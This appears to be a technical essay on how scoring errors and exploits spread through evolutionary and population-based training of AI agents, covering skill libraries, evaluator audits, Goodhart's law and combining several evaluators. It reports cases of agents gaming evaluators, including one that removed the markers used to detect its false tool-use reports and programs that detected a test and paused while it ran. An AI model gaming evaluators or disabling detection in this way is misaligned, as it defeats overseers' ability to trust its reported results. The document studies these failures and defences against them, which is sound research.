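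These figures assume that the system rescores both agents for every comparison. Population-based training comes close to this, since it rescores each copy after changing its hyperparameters. But the copy has already overwritten another agent, and rescoring won't bring that agent back. Truncation selection limits the damage by spreading the copying across several high scorers. In a population of 40, each of the worst eight agents copies a random member of the best eight, so a lucky agent among the best eight gets one copy on average. If all eight copied the top scorer, and it had only been lucky, its copies would replace a fifth of the population at once.

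A lucky score has a longer effect when the system stores it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in OpenEvolve, where a new program replaces the stored program in its archive cell only if it scores strictly higher. A lucky program therefore keeps its place until another program beats its inflated score. Its children get fresh scores, but the search continues to spend effort on them. If a system copied the score along with the agent, the inflated score would spread just like an inherited error.

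When an agent takes over a population by exploiting an error in the evaluator, its other traits spread with it. Goldberg and Deb note that features with little effect on the score can become universal because they happened to occur alongside successful ones. The population therefore inherits the agent's ordinary weaknesses and loses whatever the other lineages did better. Correcting the evaluator afterwards doesn't restore the lost features. They have to arise again through random changes, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of parts that must be right together.

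### Copied weights and a single ancestor

In population-based training, errors can spread through copied weights and hyperparameters. Jaderberg and colleagues drew complete family trees for two populations, one that generated images and one that played Atari games. In both, every final agent descended from a single initial agent. They attribute this to greedy selection and to each copy having only one parent, so the number of surviving founders can only fall. Several large families lasted a long time before only one remained.

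A single common ancestor doesn't show whether selection worked well, because founders' lineages also die out when copying is random. Biologists call this effect genetic drift, and Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) also call it selection noise in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*. The image population had 45 networks and about 200 opportunities for copying. By a rough calculation, random ranking would have left the networks with a single common ancestor after about 150 of these on average. The family trees show that whatever one founder's lineage carries can reach every agent, but they don't show that an evaluation error did so.

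The Atari tree also contains sharp drops in score from parent to copy, even late in training, while almost every network in the image population improved on its parent. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning is less stable. The winner's curse could produce the same pattern, since each Atari score was an average of only ten episodes.

### Migration between islands

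Islands slow takeover because an agent's descendants can fill only their own island until the next exchange. But if all islands use the same evaluator, an agent with an unfair advantage keeps it when it migrates. OpenEvolve arranges its islands in a ring, and each island periodically passes some of its programs to a neighbour. With 12 islands, a program that moves in one direction needs 11 migrations to reach every island.

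Poudel and colleagues report an exploit that arose while they were evolving programs to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard when the text is long. At iteration 1,073 of a run with 12 islands and 1,500 iterations, one program scored within about half a point of their best design. Later, on another island, an edit changed code that was supposed to stay fixed, and the resulting program kept the entire memory instead of discarding most of it. The evaluator gave this program an artificially high score, and its lineage displaced the earlier, legitimate program.

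The case shows that one exploit can displace the best legitimate result of a long search, even when the two arise on different islands. It is weaker evidence about migration, because a program can lead the overall ranking without spreading to other islands. We can only infer from the selection rule that a migrant with an inflated score would fill its new island.

### Examples shown to the model

An exploit can also spread between lineages without agents being copied. When OpenEvolve asks the language model for a new program, the prompt contains the parent program and three to five others from the archive, chosen for high scores or for variety. The model can take ideas from any of them, so if one uses an exploit, the new program may acquire it even if its parent lacks it. The family tree will not show where the exploit came from.

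This route could be faster than takeover, because a top-scoring program may appear in many prompts on its island as soon as the archive stores it, whereas its descendants need several rounds to become common. This is an inference from how the prompts are built, not a measurement. A developer could measure the effect by planting a harmless trick in one stored program and counting how often it appears in unrelated lineages. The warning by Ishibashi and colleagues about exploits and parent selection is also an argument rather than a measurement. Because of this concern, their system, Vesper, excludes programs that it flags as exploits from the pool of parents.

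### Shared libraries of skills

Some agents save what they learn in a library of skills or memories that they consult in later tasks. A bad entry can affect every agent that uses the library as soon as it is added, without first having to win any tournaments. It can also influence new entries if the model reads old ones while writing them.

Many skills written by language models are of little use. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues) cites a benchmark on which such skills produced no average gain, while skills curated by people raised success by 16.2 points. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), no one can guarantee when writing a skill that it is correct or that agents will follow it, and problems with either appear only when the skill runs.

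A skill can also be right for one task and wrong for the next. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) tested six methods on six benchmarks. Of 21 final skills that improved results on their training tasks, only five kept the whole improvement on test tasks. The winner's curse would explain some of the loss. The paper's own explanation is that each revision fixes the tasks that just failed, and the agent then applies that fix to every future task.

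In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether bad skills also damage the skills written after them. In each of five rounds, their agent attempted 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 three times each. The agent used a language model with fixed weights, which wrote new skills after every round based on the attempts. In one version, all the new skills went into the library, and the whole library went into the agent's prompt. In the other, each skill had to pass a series of checks before entering the library.

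| Round | Skills, unchecked | Success, unchecked | Skills, checked | Success, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The agent succeeded 46 percent of the time with three handwritten skills and no learning, so the unchecked library lost most of its gains after round 3. Shang and colleagues attribute the decline to contamination. The model reads existing skills when it writes new ones, so flawed advice can persist in later skills that never mention its source. In one example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control system Git led to two more skills in the next round, and both remained after the researchers removed the original.

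Shang and colleagues removed eight harmful source skills from the final library. Success rose by 1.7 points, out of the 12.3 points lost since round 3. When they also removed the skills descended from those eight, the total recovery reached 6.7 points. They conclude that deleting bad skills afterwards can't undo the damage.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Each success rate comes from 150 attempts, so the difference between two rates can have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points from chance alone. The drop of 12.3 points is about twice that, but it starts from the highest of five scores, which chance probably raised a little. The recoveries of 1.7 and 5.0 points are too small to distinguish from chance. The damage is also easy to reverse, because the model's weights never changed and a developer who had saved the library from round 3 could restore it to get the earlier agent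 back.

Another difficulty is that Shang and colleagues count a skill as descended from an earlier one if the earlier one was in the context when the model wrote it. Since the whole library is in the context, this would include every later skill, even those that borrowed nothing from it. A more direct test would be to repeat rounds 4 and 5 with the eight bad skills hidden from the model and check whether the new skills were better.

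A growing library can also hurt performance without any error passing from skill to skill. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) found that agents choose the wrong skill more often as the library grows, while the longer prompt alone has almost no effect. This could explain the losses that remained after Shang and colleagues removed whole lineages. But a larger library doesn't always hurt performance. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), which supplies skills to the agent, replacing task-specific skills with an accumulating library made almost no difference.

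### Checking skills before saving them

Shang and colleagues' system checks each skill before the agent can see it:

1. A program checks that the skill has the required format.
2. The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill. The skill fails if it lowers the success rate.
3. A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.
4. The system adds the surviving skills to the active library one at a time, and keeps each only if the measured success of the whole set rises.

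In round 5, the agent with the checked library scored 22 points higher than the agent with the unchecked library, and 10 points higher than the unchecked library's best round. Leaving out the test on held-out tasks lowered the score by 10 points, more than leaving out any other step. Skipping the last step lowered the score by 8 points, and the library grew from 37 to 58 skills. Skills that passed individually seem to have done harm in combination, although the 8-point drop is also not far outside the range of chance.

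All these figures come from the 50 tasks that the skills were based on, so they overstate how much the skills would help on new tasks. On 25 unseen tasks, the success rate was 44 percent with the checked library and 32 percent with the three handwritten skills, a difference of three tasks. The checked library also helped four other language models on those tasks, by 8 to 16 points. On 200 new, short command-line exercises, the checked library scored 69 percent, the unchecked one 65.5 percent and the handwritten skills 57.5 percent. The two libraries differed by only seven exercises, and the unchecked one was still clearly better than no learning.

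The checks probably kept out some harmful skills, but they also kept the library small, which may have helped by itself. Testing a library of 37 skills drawn at random from the unchecked 179 would separate the two effects. The checks also rely on a noisy evaluator. With three runs on each of the 14 tasks, a set of skills that truly lowers success by 5 points could still appear to raise it in up to about a third of evaluations.

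### An evaluator that learns from the population

Some developers retrain a learned evaluator during the run so that it can keep up with the agents' new behaviour, but this can move an error from the agents into the evaluator. For example, if a judge favours long answers, selection favours agents that pad their answers, and those answers become the judge's new training data. If the labels come from the old judge, or from another model with the same bias, the new judge learns the bias again from data that now contains few short answers. It will then favour padding even in agents unrelated to the ones that first padded their answers, so removing the original lineage won't correct the scores.

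In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that models and evaluators often converge on shared blind spots when they adapt to each other. The survey covers the training of large models in general, so this claim applies to populations by analogy. New human labels could break the cycle, provided they also cover kinds of answers that have become rare in the population.

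### A flawed reward shared by every agent

All of these routes spread an existing error, but a reward that every agent trains on can produce the same error in all of them at once. In the earlier game that rewards a useless action, the networks could all learn that action without exchanging weights, so preventing copying would not stop them from learning it.

Comparing agents within a population can't reveal a scoring error that they all share. Suppose every agent's true quality falls from 50 to 45 points during a run, while the error added to its score grows from 10 points to 25. Every score rises from 60 to 70, which looks like progress, and comparisons don't expose the error because it adds the same amount to each score. Some evaluators can't even distinguish good behaviour from bad. In an example from Wang, Tian and colleagues, a valid proof and a fabricated argument earn the same reward.

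Agents built on the same language model can also share a habit because the model had it before the search began. If the evaluator scores that habit too highly, the error affects all of them from the first round, without any training or copying.

Comparing separate training runs can help a developer tell whether an error spread by copying or arose independently in many agents. An error that began with a rare change in one agent should appear in only some runs, especially as runs tend to drift apart over time. An error that comes from the reward or the underlying model should appear in nearly all of them, as should an exploit that is easy to find. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that the behaviour is good. To check that, the developer has to use an evaluation that doesn't have the same flaw.

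## Agents that exploit the evaluator

Selection can do more than spread the exploits that a population already contains. According to a common argument, it also tends to find new ones:

1. Changes to agents sometimes produce exploits.
2. An exploit can raise an agent's score by more than any honest improvement.
3. Selection keeps the agents with the highest scores, whatever produced those scores.
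4. A longer search tries more changes, and a more capable language model proposes better ones. Both therefore find more exploits, unless someone repairs the evaluator.

Selection keeps high scorers by definition, but researchers have to measure how often exploits appear, how much they add to the score, and whether better models find more of them.

### Reports from developers and users

Researchers who evolved simulated creatures and simple programs found exploits long before language models could write code. Lehman and colleagues collected their stories, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites the collection for cases where a system follows the letter of its instructions but not the intent. In one story, creatures selected for speed evolved to be tall and gained speed by falling over. In another, a researcher tested each new program separately and removed it if it copied itself faster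 than its parent. The population evolved programs that detected the test and stopped copying themselves while it lasted. The collection can't be used to estimate how common exploits are, because people remember such stories for being surprising.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes exploits as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve, where programs evolve and the language model's weights stay fixed. Eleven mathematicians from outside Google used the system for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but its programs can return values that the function wasn't written to handle. One program returned a new type of list with its own definition of length.

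Before each run, a language model checked the setup for known loopholes, but new exploits still appeared during the search. The mathematicians therefore started with short runs, looked at what the programs were doing, tightened the evaluator and began again. Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't report how many experiments contained an exploit.

A coding agent that rewrites itself may also be able to change the records that the evaluator reads. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes such a case from a separate experiment that evolved the agent's code to stop the underlying model from falsely claiming to have run tools. The system wrote a special marker into the log whenever a tool ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have imitated the log, so the evaluator counted a false report.

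One agent reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67. Another scored highly by removing the code that logged the markers, so the evaluator could no longer detect false reports. Its instructions had said to leave the markers alone. The researchers saw more exploits when the detection code was visible to the agent, but hiding it did not stop this agent from removing the markers that the code relied on.

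In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had to correct its claim of very large speed-ups from its AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that writes programs for graphics processors. Outside users had found that some of the speed-ups weren't real, and the company acknowledged that programs had used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct results. Its researchers later published a benchmark with stricter checks.

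### How much an exploit can add

A long search can select an exploit even when exploits are rare, because the effect of the best legitimate change grows only slowly with the number of candidates. Suppose the true effects of legitimate changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, one change in 1,000 is an exploit that adds 20 points to the score, and the evaluator has no noise.

| Candidates | Best honest change, compared with the average | Chance of at least one exploit |
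|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 10% |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 63% |
| 10,000 | 7.7 points | Almost 100% |

With a hundred times as many candidates, the best honest change is about 50% larger, while the exploit goes from unlikely to almost certain to appear. The calculation covers only one round, and honest gains can add up over several.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a more general result about optimising a measure instead of the goal behind it. The outcome depends on how often the gap between the two is very large. If large gaps are common enough, which mathematicians call a long tail, optimising the measure can harm the goal. The paper distinguishes this from a weaker case, in which further optimisation neither helps nor harms the goal.

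The best evidence on the size of exploits comes from an audit by Zeng and colleagues. Some systems that evolve prompts or skills report gains of 10 to 40 points, far more than noise could explain. The audit covered the largest of these gains on 12 benchmarks, using three language models with fixed weights. For each benchmark, the researchers read the evolved instructions and picked the one that seemed most responsible for the gain. Before running the test, they wrote it as a single rule, then added only that rule to the original agent. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain.

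Many of these rules worked because of a flaw in the evaluator. On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, the grader read formulas without calculating them, so every formula counted as an empty cell. The evolved skills included an instruction to write numbers instead. On LiveMathematicianBench, 85 multiple-choice questions include the option that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option is correct in all 85, so an agent can answer them without doing any mathematics.

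Zeng and colleagues found flaws in eight of the 12 evaluations. They fixed the flaws, for example by calculating the formulas or by grading answers for meaning instead of exact wording, and rescored the same agents. The median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. The table shows gains in points for GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the audit.

| Benchmark | Reported gain | Gain from one rule | Gain after repair |
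|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 55.3 | 54.7 | 1.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 31.1 | 29.0 | 6.7 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 27.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 23.3 | 18.2 | 5.8 |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) | 21.0 | 18.9 | −0.2 |
| SearchQA (trivia with search results) | 11.5 | 8.9 | 1.6 |

The fall after repair is stronger evidence of exploits than the success of a single rule. Nine of the 27 combinations come from benchmarks where the researchers found no flaw, and the median rule recovered about 90 percent of the gain there too. One of these rules tells the agent not to pass on a user's personal details, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test, so a short instruction can produce a large and genuine improvement.

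Some of the flaws were also less harmful than the word "exploit" suggests. On AIME 2025, the answer parser accepted only a bare integer. The original GPT-5.4 nano agent scored 32 percent with this parser and 85.8 percent after the repair, so it could already solve most of the problems. During evolution, the agent learned a format that the parser could read. The reported progress is therefore misleading, but the agent still solves the problems, whereas an agent that has learned to pick one particular option on LiveMathematicianBench does so instead of doing the mathematics.

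The search also found a wording that made models use the exploit more often. With only the single rule to prefer the option, models chose it on 4 to 54 percent of the questions where it was correct. The evolved skill gave a reason for the rule, made the option the default and repeated the instruction just before the final answer. With the skill, models chose the option on 67 to 92 percent of those questions.

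On HotpotQA, 5.5 to 7.6 points of the gain remained after the repair because the evolved agents found more of the relevant articles. A legitimate improvement can also raise scores as much as an exploit if the starting agent has a serious defect. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two systems that evolve the agent's code gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and a run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. Once developers have fixed such defects, the remaining legitimate improvements are likely to be smaller, and an exploit will stand out more.

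### Why a noisy evaluator still finds exploits

The selection methods that Zeng and colleagues tested could barely distinguish good skills from bad ones, yet similar methods easily found exploits. This is because exploits have larger effects, since one can raise the score on almost every task, while many legitimate changes help on only a few.

On SpreadsheetBench, SkillOpt-Lite accepted a new skill if it scored at least 2 points higher than the current one on 39 validation tasks. Repeated scoring of GPT-5.4 nano agents on the 281 test tasks showed noise of 1.5 to 1.8 points. On 39 similar tasks, the noise would be about 4.6 points for one score and about 6.5 points for the difference between two. This gives the following chances of acceptance for a single comparison.

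| True change in the score | Chance that SkillOpt-Lite accepts it |
|---|---|
| +30 points | Almost 100% |
| +6 points | 73% |
| +1 point | 44% |
| None | 38% |
| −3 points | 22% |

A change worth 1 point is only slightly more likely to pass than a useless one, but a change worth 30 points passes every time. Writing numbers instead of formulas was worth about 30 points with the original grader, and this behaviour appeared in all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano. With the repaired grader, it was still worth about 6 points, because the software that calculated formulas didn't support some functions. Only two of the 12 skills that evolved under this grader kept the behaviour.

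Noise doesn't fully explain that drop. Half of the 12 skills contained the rule, so in at least four cases the model had the instruction but mostly didn't follow it. A larger reward for the behaviour would also have strengthened selection for better wording.

When scores are this noisy, selection favours large changes, whether they are exploits or real improvements like the longer memory on ALFWorld. Scoring each skill more often would make small real gains easier to detect, but it wouldn't stop the exploit.

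### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided this effect, now known as Goodhart's law, into four variants. Each has a counterpart in training by selection.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Counterpart in training by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure matches the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly luck or error | The winner's curse |
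| Extremal | The measure matches the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes | Unusual programs that the evaluator's author never considered |
| Causal | The measure goes along with the goal but doesn't cause it | Padding that raises a judge's marks |
| Adversarial | Someone deliberately games the measure | An agent that removes the markers used to detect false reports |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Discounting a winner's score for noise is one such correction. The extremal variant is harder to foresee, because the measure works well for typical agents but fails suddenly when optimisation goes far enough.

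One of the mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study anticipated such a failure while trying to find a few planes that together cut every edge of a shape. The AlphaEvolve team thought the score gave the search too little direction, and the mathematician asked whether it could include partial credit for cutting most of the edges. But the mathematician also warned that cutting 99 percent of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them, so the team added a large penalty for each missed edge.

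*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that, in the causal variant, changing the measure may not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The same paper left the adversarial variant out of its predictions because its models weren't capable enough to manipulate the measure. Three years later, the agent that removed its markers came much closer to such manipulation.

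Exploits are easy to sort into these variants after the fact, but the labels are hard to verify. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call the four variants "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" and ask for evidence of the mechanism in each case. For example, a program with the expected outputs written into its code might come from an accidental edit or from a model that had worked out how the test operates. The score would be the same in both cases, so a developer would have to look at the model's written reasoning or repeat the search with the test hidden to tell which happened.

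### Better models and longer searches

The claim that more capable models find more exploits has mixed support. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks such as processing data and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or taking the answer from a nearby file. The agents worked alone, without evolution.

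The models exploited the tasks in 0 to 13.9 percent of attempts. The rate depended strongly on how developers had trained the models after the initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but their rates were 0.6 and 13.9 percent. The developers trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and V3 mostly on example answers. Since the two training procedures also differ in other ways, the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

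More capable models therefore don't always exploit the evaluator more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer models in the test, had an exploit rate of 0 percent, but with only a few dozen attempts per model, its true rate could be several percent. Even models with rates near zero took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks. This matters for evolutionary search because honest improvements usually become harder to find as a run goes on.

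When models took a shortcut, they explicitly justified it in their written reasoning 72 percent of the time, often presenting it as ordinary problem-solving. A language model that proposes changes therefore doesn't have to find an exploit by chance, as random mutation does.

Thaman also tested simple repairs, such as removing access to files that the agent didn't need. They lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a drop from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent, without reducing success on the tasks. That is a large improvement for a single agent, but if each candidate in an evolutionary search had an independent 0.8 percent chance of containing an exploit, a search with 500 candidates would have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one exploit. The real chance could be lower, because some tasks may have no loopholes left after the repair.

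Repaired evaluators can also have flaws. The new SpreadsheetBench grader calculated formulas but compared only the resulting values, so an agent could pass by writing the correct number where the user had asked for a formula, even though the number wouldn't update when the data changed. Under this grader, AHE, a system that evolves an agent's code, gained 11 to 13 points with two models on tasks that asked for a formula, and only 3 to 4 points on the rest.

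### A lineage that exploited less

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where exploits became less common under selection. The system, AIDE², has two loops, and neither changes the models' weights. In the inner loop, a research agent improves the code for a task and sees a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions score better on private data that the research agent never sees. In an eight-day run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

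Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this lineage on speeding up small programs for graphics processors, a type of task that had played no part in selection. The agents saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then used the finished programs in training complete neural networks and measured how much of the speedup survived. By this test, the starting agent exploited the public score in 55 percent of cases, the agent accepted at step 47 in 39 percent, and the one accepted at step 85 in 32 percent. An agent that the company's engineers had developed by hand over two years also exploited it in 39 percent of cases.

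The test covered only 38 combinations of program and neural network. If these were independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two rates by about 11 points, and the fall from 55 to 32 percent is about twice that. The combinations share some programs, which probably makes the uncertainty larger. The final agent's lead over the hand-built one is about three cases. All the rates come from one run.

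Even so, a decline makes sense given how AIDE² selects its agents. If an agent raises the public score with a trick that fails on private data, its private grade doesn't improve, so selection doesn't favour it. Srikanth and colleagues correctly note that the loop never explicitly optimised for the decline, but the private grade did reward agents whose gains carried over to new data, and such agents may exploit less on other tasks too.

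The researchers can't say which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is a sentence that the final agent adds to every request for code, reminding the model that private data will decide its score. The researchers ruled out another rewrite, a penalty for unusually high scores, because it never changed which solution the agent chose.

The final agent also repaired a flaw in an evaluator. In one task, a single failed test case made the scoring script crash on all the others, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it could have exploited the broken script instead. The patch was reasonable, since a failure in one case is not evidence about the others. But the outer loop received only the grade, so it would also have kept a dishonest patch if that had raised the grade more.

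### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less?

In evolution strategies, the score changes a model's weights directly, and no agent is copied whole into the next round. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to train language models with up to 8 billion weights. They claim that it exploits rewards less than reinforcement learning does. Each round has four steps:

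1. The system makes 30 versions of the current model by adding small random numbers to all its weights.
2. It scores the answers that each version gives.
3. It subtracts the average score from each version's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores.
4. It moves the current model's weights towards the versions that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

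In symbols, if ε is the set of random numbers added to a version and z is that version's score after the third step, the update is

**new weights = old weights + α × average of (z × ε)**

where α sets the size of the step.

Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers, using either reinforcement learning or evolution strategies. They report that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless a penalty was added, while those trained with evolution strategies behaved reasonably. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning improves a single model, whereas evolution strategies improve the average score of many similar models. An exploit that depends on very precise weights will fail in most of these models and add little to the average.

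For example, suppose an exploit is worth 20 points but works in only a tenth of the versions. It adds 2 points to the average, so a genuine improvement that adds 5 points in every version will beat it. If the exploit works in nine versions out of ten, it adds 18 points and beats the improvement. The explanation therefore applies only to fragile exploits. It doesn't apply to simple habits, such as padding answers for a judge that favors longer ones, because these are likely to survive small changes to the weights.

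The evidence also covers only one kind of behaviour, conciseness, which is easier to measure than most qualities that developers care about. To compare the methods fairly, a developer would have to check models that have reached the same reward, since one method may exploit a flawed reward less only because it optimises that reward less.

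## Several evaluators instead of one

An exploit relies on a flaw in a particular evaluator, so a developer can try to block it by adding more evaluators. Redundancy, which means using the same kind of evaluator several times, reduces random error. Examples are five runs of one judge or five reward models trained on the same data. Revealing an error that one kind of evaluator makes every time requires diversity, which means using evaluators that fail in different ways, such as a test suite, a language-model judge, a human reader or, in a game, an opponent.

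### What several evaluators are worth

Suppose m evaluators score an agent and the system averages their scores. Each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of e, and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that one evaluator's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same error. The variance of the summed errors consists of m terms of e², one per evaluator, and m(m − 1) terms of r × e², two for each pair. Dividing by m² gives

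**variance of the mean = e² × (r + (1 − r)/m)**

Independent evaluators would have r = 0, and n of them would give a variance of e²/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent evaluators that the group is worth:

**equivalent number = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)**

Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent judges, and ten are equivalent to 1.82. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/r, so it never exceeds 2 for these judges.

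The same formula applies to repeats of a single evaluator because they share its inherited error. In the earlier example with 20 candidates, each scoring had noise with a standard deviation of 4 points and inherited error with a standard deviation of 2. Inherited error therefore accounts for 4 of the 20 units of variance, so r is 0.2, and averaging any number of repeats is no more accurate than averaging five independent scorings. The table shows three ways to use 16 scorings per candidate in that example.

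| Evaluators | Winner's real lead | Inherited error in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| One, 16 times | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Four whose inherited errors have a correlation of 0.5, four times each | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Four with unrelated inherited errors, four times each | 3.1 | 0.8 |

All three arrangements reduce the noise equally. Using diverse evaluators selects a better winner and removes most of the undeserved part of its score, but the improvement is much smaller if the evaluators share half of their inherited error.

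### Why selection makes shared errors worse

Selection favours agents that several evaluators overrate at once. If five judges' errors each have variance e² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, shared error contributes 0.5e² to the variance of their mean score, and independent error contributes only 0.1e². Five sixths of the error in the winner's lead will therefore be shared, and asking the same judges to score the winner again won't reveal that shared error.

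A low average correlation doesn't rule out a serious shared flaw. Suppose each of three judges is independently fooled by 1 percent of candidates, and 1 candidate in 10,000 also fools all three through a flaw they share. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.01, so by the formula, which describes typical candidates, the three judges are equivalent to 2.94 independent ones. But selection picks exceptional candidates, and in a search with 10,000 candidates, the chance that at least one fools all three is 63 percent, compared with 1 percent without the shared flaw.

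The correlation may also rise during the search. Wang and colleagues write that strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends more on superficial features. Evaluators trained on similar data have the same gaps, so their scores can be wrong together on these outputs even if they rarely were on ordinary ones.

### A test of independence

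The classic test comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several people write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The claim that this makes the system highly reliable assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

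The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the tests. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Voting can't correct such failures. Program 8 failed on 323 tests, and program 20, from the other university, failed on all of these too. Programs 3 and 20 failed together on 325 tests. A two-out-of-three vote among programs 3, 8 and 20 would have lacked a correct majority on at least 325 tests, slightly worse than program 8 alone. Other trios would have done much better, and any trio with two of the six flawless programs would never have failed.

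Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results after rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation could also apply to evaluators that developers repair whenever they notice a flaw.

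The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson caution that other programs might behave differently. They defend the work against supporters of N-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also call the independence assumption problematic and argue that experiments can't justify it for software that must almost never fail.

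The question matters again because language models make it easy to produce extra programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. A developer could produce five test suites for an evolving agent in the same way. But if one model writes all five, they may share more mistakes than the programs written by 27 different people did.

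### Ways of combining scores

The rule for combining scores determines how many evaluators an exploit must work on to succeed. In this example, three evaluators score three agents, and the pass mark is 65. Agent A is sound. Agent B is worse but exploits a flaw in evaluator 1. Agent C is the best, but evaluator 3 scores it too low, perhaps because the agent solves the task in an unusual way.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
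|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| Evaluator 1 | 71 | 100 | 81 |
| Evaluator 2 | 69 | 61 | 79 |
| Evaluator 3 | 70 | 59 | 40 |
| Mean | 70 | 73 | 67 |
| Median | 70 | 61 | 79 |
| Minimum | 69 | 59 | 40 |
| Majority (two must pass it) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Veto (all must pass it) | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The mean selects the exploit, because one very high score can outweigh two ordinary ones. The median ranks all three agents correctly. The minimum puts the best agent last, below the exploit, and the veto rejects that agent too. Some systems subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Disagreement shows that some evaluator is wrong but not which one, and the scores of B and C have exactly the same variance, so both agents would lose the same number of points.

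When no evaluator makes a large error, the mean makes the best use of the scores. In the earlier example of two agents with true qualities of 50 and 47 points, the worse agent won 34 percent of the time with one evaluator when noise was the only error. With three such evaluators, it would win about 23 percent of the time under the mean, 26 percent under the median and 29 percent under the minimum.

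A veto stops more exploits than a majority vote but rejects many more good agents. The next table assumes that each evaluator wrongly fails 10 percent of good agents and wrongly passes 10 percent of exploits. In the last two columns, all three evaluators make half of these mistakes together, which gives their errors a correlation of about 0.47.

| Rule | Good agents rejected, independent errors | Exploits accepted, independent errors | Good agents rejected, shared errors | Exploits accepted, shared errors |
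|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Veto by any of three | 27% | 0.1% | 19% | 5% |

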